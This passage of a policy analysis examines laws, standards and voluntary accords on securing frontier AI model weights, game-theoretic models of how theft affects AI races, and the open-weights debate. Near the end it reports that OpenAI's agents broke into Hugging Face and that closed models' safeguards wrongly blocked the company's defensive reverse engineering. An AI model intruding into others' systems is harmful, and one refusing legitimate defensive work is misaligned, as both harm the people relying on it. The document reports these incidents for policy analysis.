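The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. It also called for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would lead that work with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research centres. RAND runs several such centres, so it could be included.

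The Plan's most demanding language concerns data centres for military and intelligence use. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, these must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This standard is very close to RAND's definition of SL5, but it applies to facilities that serve the government, and the labs train and store their commercial models elsewhere. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Plan doesn't formally bind anyone, including federal agencies.

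Six weeks before the Plan came out, Representative Darin LaHood introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in the House with support from both parties. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government networks and spies on foreign ones, write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft. According to Congress.wiki (2025), the NSA would look for weak points at the leading developers and their data centres, identify what would do most harm if stolen, such as weights or core research insights, and propose ways to detect and stop an attack. It would also consider when security needs might require heavy government involvement, and sketch how the government could build highly secure AI systems itself.

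Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the government would eventually run the most advanced AI project, partly because companies could not keep its secrets. The bill calls only for a hypothetical plan, but it shows that some legislators take the possibility seriously.

Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored a similar bill in the Senate, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. FedScoop reports that the Senate bill's playbook would include measures to protect model weights. Neither bill would oblige a lab to follow the NSA's advice. *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classes the Senate bill as applying mainly to the government. PolicySoup's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* lists the House bill as still in committee.

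Congress did legislate on the security of AI that the military buys. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework covering theft, tampering, insiders and suppliers, and to work it into its contracting rules. This could affect the labs, because they sell to the military and would have to meet the rules to win contracts. But a lab might comply by securing a separate copy of its model for the Pentagon and leaving its other systems unchanged.

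### NIST's draft and its workshop

In July 2026, NIST responded to the Action Plan's call for standards with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft builds on NIST's earlier security work on scientific supercomputers and examines how data centres built for AI differ. Tomlinson works at CAISI, part of NIST. According to the draft, nobody has yet established standards or best practices specifically for the security of AI data centres, and it is meant as groundwork for them.

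Most of the draft is a list of threats. Some also appear in RAND's catalogue, such as disloyal staff and tampered hardware. Others come from how AI data centres work. For example, each server has a small management processor that lets an administrator control the machine remotely, independently of its main software. An intruder who takes over this processor can plant code that survives a disk wipe and a full reinstall. Training one model across several sites exposes the links between them to interception, the same problem that led the SL5 Task Force to consider couriers. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as potential insiders.

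The paper's recommendations are much more general than the SL5 standard. They include keeping detailed logs, requiring human approval for critical actions, checking every user and program continuously, and using chips that keep data encrypted while processing it. The paper claims that continuous checking, known as "zero trust", prevents model theft even when an intruder has compromised one component. This claim is too strong, because a capable state can be expected to get through several layers of defence, which is why RAND's higher levels require so many.

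The draft doesn't set a protection level or name the attackers a data centre should be able to stop. It mentions limits on the rate of incoming and outgoing data in only one sentence, as something some high-security centres might add, whereas the SL5 standard bases its whole defence of model weights on such a limit. It also leaves out buildings, supply chains and staff, which take a lab longest to change. A related project will cover them.

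Companies can ignore the draft for now, but that may change. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that earlier voluntary NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts, including the general catalogue of controls that RAND adapted for its SL3 plan. The firm encouraged its readers to comment on the draft before 25 September and to ask for enough flexibility in their responsibilities. Wiley earns money by helping companies with such comments, but its advice is a reminder that data centre operators will also press NIST, usually for looser rules than security advocates want.

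The advocates presented their work at NIST's workshop on AI data centre security on 22 and 23 July, a few days before NIST released the draft. The NIST (2026) agenda lists 19 talks besides the keynotes, four of them from RAND or the SL5 project. Lisa Thiergart presented SL5 as an overlay for data centres that must withstand attacks by states, and Jair Aguirre presented RAND's SL3 standard. Erich Devendorf, also of RAND, spoke about integrity, and Luis Cosio described an adaptation of the American intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened the event, and most of the other speakers came from technology companies, universities and government laboratories.

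That gave the two groups direct access to the people writing the standard. But the workshop ended only four days before the draft appeared, so the talks are very unlikely to have changed it. Any influence should show in the final version or in the project on buildings and staff.

### Khanna's letters and the White House accord

In late September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of a Reuters report, quotes from the letters. Khanna warned that the theft of an advanced model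 by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. He also wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

Both warnings closely match Aschenbrenner's. The request would also help expose secret thefts, because no law makes the labs tell the public about every attempt. But a single member of the minority party cannot compel an answer, so companies can decline or describe their defences in the same general terms they already publish. None of the five replied immediately to Reuters' request for comment.

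On 29 September, the day before the date on Khanna's letters, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

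Outside audits could still ease the problem that Stein-Perlman described, that no lab can see how secure its competitors are, because an auditor could check a lab's security without publishing details that would help thieves. This would only work if the auditor examined how well the lab protects its model weights, compared that protection with a named level such as SL3 or SL4, and told the other signatories the result. Competitors would learn little from an auditor who only confirmed that a company follows its own policy, since the policy could be weak.

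In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The longest of its five groups of recommendations covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The report is mainly about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models and Chinese developers' copying of American models through distillation. Legislators can see these problems more easily than the theft of weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese companies of distillation, but nobody has publicly confirmed that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. So Congress may pay for better defences but aim them mostly at distillation, which hardly any of the SL5 measures would stop.

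### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union has gone furthest towards a general legal duty to secure AI models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The requirement has applied since August 2025 and covers American companies that offer such models in Europe.

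The Act doesn't explain what "adequate" means. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, partly defines it. A draft from March 2025 would have committed signatories to at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. Under the final version, published that July, each company instead sets its own security goal and names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which fits the argument that a theft matters only when the stolen model is ahead of the open ones.

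The code's final wording still constrains labs somewhat. A lab that expects attacks from state hackers, as Anthropic does, would seemingly have to include them in its security goal at some point. The code also names insider threats without exempting sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic excludes from its ASL-3 standard. It is unclear whether that exclusion is compatible with the code, because that depends on how strictly the European Commission reads the text.

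Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with $30 billion in sales would face a maximum fine of $900 million. Even if the Commission imposed that fine every year, it would not quite cover the missing $1 billion in the earlier example. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, which is a more serious threat, but it would probably hesitate to do so over a security weakness that no thief had yet exploited.

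California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that includes how it protects unreleased model weights from being changed or copied by insiders or outsiders. It must then follow that framework or pay a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require any particular level of protection, so a lab below SL3 can comply if it describes its defences accurately.

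California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a state stole a model and used it for espionage, the lab would therefore not have to report the theft, even if it noticed. Anthropic's proposal to treat the theft itself as a critical incident would close this gap. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version resembles California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

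| Measure | Protection it calls for | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, on data centres for military and intelligence use | Able to resist the most capable states | Recommendation |
| Defence authorization act for 2026, section 1513 | A framework for AI that the Pentagon buys | Binds the Pentagon, and reaches companies through contracts |
| NIST's draft on AI data centres | No level set | Voluntary draft |
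| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Binding, with fines |
| EU code of practice | A goal chosen by the company, covering at least insiders and non-state outsiders | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever practices the company publishes | Binding, with penalties up to $1 million |
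| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

No measure that directly binds labs mentions SL4, SL5 or any equivalent. The two US documents that come closest to protection against nation-states cover the government's own facilities and purchases.

### How much of this came from the safety community?

The community's work shows most clearly in the European draft code, which named SL3, a level on RAND's security scale, less than a year after the full study came out. The final version dropped the level, so the draft is better evidence that the community had access to the people writing rules for the whole industry than that it had lasting influence. The scale's approach remains in the requirement that a company say which attackers it means to stop.

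The American documents provide less evidence of where their ideas came from. Guo and Tomlinson's draft has 50 references, none of them to work by RAND or the SL5 Task Force. It builds on NIST's own supercomputer guidance and cites Anthropic on distillation. Both the draft and the SL5 standard include rate limits on outgoing data, but NIST could have taken that idea from the officials who protect secret networks, who have long controlled what leaves them.

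The AI safety community's influence on the Action Plan is harder to judge. The Plan's phrase about the most capable nation-state actors sounds like SL5, and it also recommends research on "AI control", a term from AI safety. Someone involved in the drafting evidently knew that literature. But American officials already had other reasons to worry about theft. The law firm Steptoe links the Plan's security clauses to recent criminal charges for attempted theft of trade secrets. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would also want secure data centres for their own AI work even if RAND had never published its scale.

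The sponsors of the House bill gave a similar reason. MeriTalk quotes Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, as saying that the United States "must win the AI race". Officials could well have come up with a playbook against Chinese espionage without hearing from safety advocates. It is more likely that the 2024 RAND study, which argued for treating model weights as a distinct asset, influenced the focus on weights rather than trade secrets in general. This is an inference from timing, and the bill's drafters may have had other sources.

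Advocacy can also matter by making a measure happen sooner. If NIST would have written a standard for AI data centres by 2030 anyway, and outside work lets it finish in 2028, advocates have gained two years of protection. That gain would be large if labs first hold models that automate AI research during those two years, but small if labs ignore the standard until a contract or a law makes them follow it.

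RAND and the SL5 Task Force have probably contributed most by having detailed documents ready. An official who decides that a data centre must withstand a foreign intelligence service still needs someone to specify the doors, the chips and the limits on outgoing data. Few other groups have published such specifications, and in July 2026 NIST invited RAND and the task force to present theirs. Paying engineers to finish the SL5 standard therefore looks like a more promising use of a donor's money than another general appeal to Congress, where members of both parties already say they want model weights protected.

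## Does better security encourage companies and states to race?

John Moolenaar and Ro Khanna both want model weights protected, partly so that the United States stays ahead of China. People who want the race to slow down have a reason to hesitate about better security, because it makes a lead easier to keep and so may make getting ahead more attractive.

### What theft does to the prize

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, software engineer Peter Jordan compares two extreme worlds. In one, anyone can easily steal any model, so training one brings no lasting profit or military advantage and hardly anyone pays for it. AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) would arrive only if some rich group funded it as charity, believing it would be good for everyone. In the other world, theft is impossible, and whichever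 company or country reaches AGI first could dominate everyone else. The real world lies between the two, but Jordan suspects that each step towards security makes investing and racing more appealing, because fewer actors can steal the resulting model.

Another post on the same forum applies the idea to rival states. If the loser can steal the winner's model, the lead won't last, so winning is worth less and losing hurts less. Better security makes winning worth more and losing hurt more. The writer called this one plausible downside and did not claim that security does harm overall.

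Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 100. The loser steals the winning model with probability p, in which case the two split the prize equally. On average the winner gets 100 − 50p and the loser gets 50p, a gap of 100 × (1 − p). At p = 0.8 the winner expects 60 and the loser 40, a gap of 20. If better security cuts p to 0.2, they expect 90 and 10, a gap of 80.

The gap affects whether a country cuts corners on safety. If skipping some safety tests would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, skipping them is worth 2 when the gap is 20 and 8 when the gap is 80. A government that valued the tests at 5 would therefore run them when p is 0.8 (a gap of 20) and skip them when p is 0.2 (a gap of 80). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same point about very large prizes, warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing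 control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Very weak security can make losing the better outcome. Suppose only the winner pays the 30 it takes to build the model. At p = 0.8, the winner is left with 30 and the loser expects 40, so each country would rather let the other go first, as in Jordan's insecure world.

The example exaggerates the effect if a thief cannot use a stolen model as well as its owner can. Suppose the thief has a fifth of the winner's chips and gets a sixth of the prize. The gap is then about 73 at p = 0.8 and 93 at p = 0.2. Security still raises the stakes, but by 20 points instead of 60.

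### What theft does to the leader's lead

Theft also takes away the time that a careful leader needs. If a theft would put its rival level and has probability p, a leader that is 12 months ahead can expect to keep (1 − p) × 12 months of its lead, or 2.4 months at p = 0.8 and 9.6 months at p = 0.2. The leader could use those months to test its models or negotiate with its rival without falling behind, and this possibility is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting better security.

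Both effects depend on 1 − p, so the security that quadruples the leader's margin also quadruples the gap between winning and losing. Let m be the share of the margin that the leader spends on caution, and let k be the months of caution that a larger prize costs for each point of the gap. The net gain in time for caution, compared with a world where theft is certain, is

(1 − p) × (12m − 100k)

If the leader spends half its margin on caution, 12m is 6 months, and the net gain is positive as long as k is below 0.06. At k = 0.03, cutting p from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the gain from 0.6 months to 2.4. At k = 0.09, the same cut increases the loss from 0.6 months to 2.4. Better security therefore magnifies the net gain or loss, but whether it helps depends on m and k, which nobody has measured.

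An average may also understate how much a theft hurts the leader, because a frightened government plans for the worst case. One participant in a forum debate imagined a leading country with a model that automates 90% of AI research. At full speed, the country could build a far superhuman system in about eight months. Its rival has a fifth of the computing power and would probably need 40 months with a stolen copy of the model, but the leader can't rule out five months. Without a copy, the rival would first need at least a year to build a similar model, so the leader could count on 17 months. The participant thought the leader could then devote more than half its computing power to safety and still have time to negotiate, but also worried that a leader working in secret would use the time to grab power.

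### Where theft fits in models of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to its builder, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

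When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected value of about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if that ratio exceeds 1.

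The model contains no theft, but theft would change both parts of the ratio. A rival that steals a model during the race reduces Δ. A rival that expects to steal the finished AI has less to fear from losing, so e is smaller. Suppose weak security gives Δ = 0.15 and e = 0.3, and good security would double both:

| What the lab protects | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
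|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only the finished AI | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Only the models built during the race | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| Everything | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |

The two effects cancel out when security covers everything equally. The worst case is security that arrives late. Another participant in the forum debate gave an example in which a lab builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research, China steals it, and the US government secures the lab soon afterwards. The United States then has to race against a rival that has the stolen model, and the winner can now keep the prize. So anyone who expects the government to step in eventually has a reason to want strong security earlier, even if they accept Jordan's argument.

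A recent model by an economist gives an idea of how much the prize might matter. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three labs from the point where AI automates the engineering of machine learning to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that moves faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize and raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt all three. How decisive an early arrival is makes a large difference:

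| How much arriving early improves a lab's odds | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

Gan doesn't model theft either. But if there were a 50% chance that theft would leave all three labs with equal shares of the prize, each lab's reason to hurry would weaken as much as if the advantage of arriving early were halved. With these figures, that would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, a strong result for Jordan's side. The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing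 power on research.

Theft can also add a competitor, which raises the risk. With two racing labs instead of three, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 53%. If a thief then joins as a third lab, and the threat of theft halves the advantage of arriving early, the chance is 49%. The extra racer therefore cancels nearly all of the benefit of reducing that advantage.

Gan also found that if every lab published its findings at once, the labs would slow down as much as under a common rule, because none could get ahead. This resembles Jordan's insecure world, but real theft spreads findings much less evenly. A state that copies OpenAI's model will not pass it to Anthropic, so the two American companies still have strong reason to race each other.

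### A leader with a foreign rival

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, through theft or otherwise. That source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

If the leader uses those 12 months for a pause with continued safety research, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe is 29%, compared with 80% when both race. Halving the rate at which knowledge spreads, which Gan treats as a stand-in for protecting training methods, lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 25% if the pause stays at 12 months, and to 18% if the leader extends it for as long as is safe. So about three fifths of the benefit depends on the leader using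 the extra time to pause for longer rather than to race.

In this model the follower always races at full speed, so losing access to the leader's secrets cannot make it try harder. The model therefore leaves out Jordan's effect, just as Gan's model of three labs leaves out foreign rivals. Each model includes only one side of the argument, so comparing their percentages would not show which side is stronger.

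Together, though, the models show why labs may use only a small share of the margin for caution. In the three-lab model, a common rule would stretch the dangerous period to 69 months. If American labs slowed that much while a foreign follower kept going, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months, so domestic restraint needs a lead over the rest of the world. But without a common rule, the labs would use up that lead competing with each other, and security would have added little caution. Anthropic promises to delay while it has a significant lead, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

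Security might also help two countries agree to pause together. An agreement works only if a country that discovers cheating can restart its own programme before the cheater catches up. In Gan's main example, the follower could initially catch up in 12 months, and this condition holds for about 19 months, until growing computing power lets a cheater catch up too quickly. Better security slows the spread of secrets, which gives the leader more time to respond. However, a follower may see stealing secrets as protection against a leader that cheats, and might demand something in return for giving it up.

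### Why do investors pay for models that can be stolen?

Jordan noticed that investors weren't behaving as his own argument implied they should. He thought governments could almost certainly steal models from the three leading labs, so investors should expect to lose their prize and refuse to fund the labs. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI. He could not explain this, and found it equally mysterious that companies pay to build open models.

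Part of the answer is probably that a developer loses few sales when a state steals its model. A business that uses Claude wants a reliable service, regular updates and legal recourse when things go wrong, and a foreign intelligence agency offers none of these. Open-weight developers such as Z.ai show that companies will train models even when anyone can download the weights for free. Investors may also expect their company's next model to make the stolen one obsolete.

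Investors may instead underestimate the risk. If so, a large public theft could frighten them, and security that prevented one would sustain investment. But RAND publicly described the labs' vulnerability in 2024, and investors still valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. That is decent evidence that fear of theft by states doesn't restrain commercial investment much at present. Better security therefore wouldn't speed it up much, so k is probably low for companies today.

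This evidence is harder to apply to governments. A state that wants military dominance doesn't need customers, and it cares a great deal whether its main rival has the same model. Jordan's argument is strongest for a government-run project close to AGI, but no such project exists, so there is no record of how officials would respond. Better security may also push a rival government that can no longer copy models to spend more on its own.

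### What rivals know about each other

The prize depends on how secure people expect the leader to be, while the leader's margin depends on how secure it actually is. If everyone believes p is 0.8 but it is really 0.2, the gap that tempts them to race is only 20, and the leader can expect to keep 9.6 months. If they believe p is 0.2 but it is really 0.8, the gap is 80 and the margin is 2.4 months. A lab that overrates its own defences therefore faces both a stronger temptation to race and a smaller margin. This is a good reason to fund honest outside testing, even for someone who doubts that more security is always better.

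Spying may also calm a race. In the forum debate, one writer argued that a country will race harder if it fears that its rival has a decisive model and can't check. He compared this with nuclear weapons, where two equally armed sides may both build more because each fears the other is ahead. A country that steals its rival's model learns exactly what the rival has. Others suggested giving rivals limited access through a paid service, but a country could offer a weakened model and hide its best one. They also pointed out that stealing a model to inspect it gives the thief the model, unlike counting a rival's warheads.

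Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the teams are safest when none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. With two teams at maximum enmity, and capability ranging from 0 to 2 so that it counts for more than safety, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. When enmity is high or capability matters a lot, they suggest encouraging teams to lock up their private knowledge, which is an argument for lab security. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

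The benefit of ignorance may not last in a race where the teams can respond to each other. Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms adjusting their speed as they go and found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep a slower pace. Security that hides training methods but lets outsiders verify how capable a lab's models are might avoid both problems, but it would be difficult to build for the reasons the forum writers gave.

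### Evidence from games and experiments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model, so no one has observed how companies or states change their plans after such a theft. The available evidence comes from simulated races with human participants.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games that simulated an AI race. Theft of model weights or training secrets was among the most common events in every game. The paper concludes that failing to prevent such thefts was among the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in a race. This supports the view that weak security makes a race more dangerous, at least once the stakes are high. But players don't suffer the consequences of a war, and the people running the games already considered theft an important risk. The result also concerns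 how a race ends, while Jordan's question is how many people would join it and how fast they would go.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices in a short, simplified race to a player's position and to what the opponent does. If real developers behave the same way, a theft might make the thief more careful, since it is no longer behind, and make the robbed leader less careful. However, the main findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The researchers also varied only the risk a player ran personally and kept the incentive to outpace the rival constant, so the experiment can't show whether a larger prize makes people less careful, which the racing objection depends on.

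### Thieves who aren't in the race

Jordan left misuse out of his argument to keep it short, and conceded that the case for more security is much stronger for someone who mainly worries about misuse. But he added that if everyone can see that labs are insecure, companies may decide not to create dangerous abilities because they realise criminals will get hold of them. Companies' behaviour so far gives little support for this hope, since Anthropic built Mythos Preview while admitting that it could not keep out the most capable states.

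The concession also limits which kinds of security the objection applies to. A terrorist group with a stolen model might kill many people, but it isn't competing to build AGI and would take almost none of the prize, so keeping it out barely changes anyone's reason to race. The same is true of most criminal gangs, although a gang could sell its copy to a rival company or government. SL3 should also stop some industrial spies who work for competitors. Even with these exceptions, the racing objection has little force against bringing labs up to SL3. It applies mainly to SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop the states that could use a stolen model to catch up.

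## Does lab security advocacy protect incumbents and closed models?

SL4 and SL5 would also cost far more than SL3, and large companies can afford that more easily than small ones. So critics have reason to ask who gains from calls for tighter security. A rule requiring every developer to meet these levels might drive smaller firms out of the market. People might also use warnings about stolen weights to argue against publishing weights at all. And a lab that hides its work from spies may also hide it from regulators, journalists and voters.

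### Would security rules shut out smaller firms?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage, for example when a big company supports requirements that its rivals can't afford. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting startups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation after Anthropic described a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable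 studies to win rules that would shut out open models.

LeCun's objection extends to rules for guarding weights, though neither man was talking about them. CFA Institute (2026) quotes his advice, "Do not regulate research and development", and his warning that doing so creates "regulatory capture by big tech". A lab has to protect a model from the moment training ends, long before any customer uses it, so a security rule regulates research.

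The worry has a sound economic basis, because much of the cost of security is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose every frontier developer had to run the $2 billion programme from the earlier example. Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*), so it would spend about 3% of its revenue. A challenger with revenue of $1 billion would have to spend twice its revenue.

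That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to criticism that the investor Gavin Baker had made on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Amodei said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Such exemptions fully protect a startup that builds a modest model for lawyers or hospitals. They do less for a company that wants to compete with Anthropic, since it would have to cross the threshold and would face the whole cost just as it became a serious rival.

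Even for that company, security would probably not be the main obstacle. If a challenger needed $20 billion a year for chips and staff (an invented figure), the security programme would add 10% to that. Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, compares AI rules with food safety rules, which big restaurant chains probably find easier to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and losing even one would matter.

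Governments could reduce the burden with public money. RAND and the SL5 Task Force already publish their designs, so a small firm doesn't have to pay for its own. If five firms evenly split the cost of a shared secure facility that cost $2 billion a year, each would pay $400 million. But that one building would hold five labs' weights, making it an extremely attractive target.

RAND-style security standards apply only to weights that a developer keeps private, so a company that publishes its weights has nothing left to guard. On its own, a strict standard therefore makes closed models more expensive and gives open-weight developers a cost advantage, an effect missing from the capture argument. A closed lab that wanted to use security to keep out competitors would also need a rule that stopped other companies from publishing their weights.

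### From stolen weights to published ones

Theft and publication have much the same effect, because the developer loses control of the model either way. Someone who thinks the theft of a particular model would be a disaster therefore can't easily approve of its developer publishing it. But this reasoning applies only to models as capable as the one they fear losing, so it isn't a reason to oppose publishing a model that adds little to what people can already download.

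The question became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter that urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the weekend. The list grew to 77 organisations within days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), and to more than 270 by 3 August.

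*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts, argues that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It adds that concentrating the strongest AI in a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories concede that developers can't recall open weights or easily trace modified versions, but argue that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'.

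An incident that same month supports them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to investigate the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude. Their safeguards wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. Hugging Face signed the letter and its business depends on sharing models, but the closed models' failure did slow its response to a real emergency.

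Anthropic was the only frontier lab that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Three days later, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thought that a ban on Chinese models would fail to achieve its purpose, because it would restrict law-abiding American businesses but probably not terrorists. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would train a powerful model in secret and never release it.

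Amodei disagreed with the letter about defence. He wrote that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while a vaccine takes years to deliver even in the best case. The Hugging Face incident is not evidence against this, since it concerned hacking, where attackers and defenders can use the same tools. So the case for publishing a model is much stronger if it is good at finding software flaws than if it can design a pathogen.

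He wants governments to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

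The testing proposal could have this effect without any ban. A tester has to judge an open-weight model with its refusals removed, because someone will remove them, but can judge a closed model together with its monitoring and account bans. Two equally capable models could then get different verdicts, and only the closed company could bring its model to market. That difference is fair only if nobody steals the closed model's weights. A tester who gave a lab credit for its monitoring would have to consider the chance of theft, which is not reassuringly low when the thief is a capable state and the lab is at or below SL3. Closed developers would therefore need better security, among other things, to justify different treatment. The letter's remark that closed models "can be breached" supports more security at least as well as it supports open weights.

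Companies on both sides of this dispute have commercial motives. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia would sell more chips if more people ran their own models, and that software companies such as Replit want cheaper models to build on. OpenAI may simply dislike officials deciding which models a company can offer. Its signature is also weak evidence of its views on open models, because two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

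LeCun rejects the argument's premise rather than its use against open models. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers of AI in cyberattacks and bioweapons widely overstated. He compared limiting access on security grounds to restricting the printing press, and called it "akin to medieval obscurantism". He fears that a few American and Chinese companies will come to filter nearly everything people read. Someone who agrees with him about the dangers has much less reason to fear either open weights or criminals stealing closed ones, so they should rank lab security low, whatever they think of the companies' motives.

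Open models may face a bigger threat from the Chinese government than from security advocates. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technology exports, many of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft doesn't make clear what counts as exporting a model. If it covered the release of weights, the Chinese companies that now publish the strongest open models might have to stop releasing them.

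### Distillation as a test case

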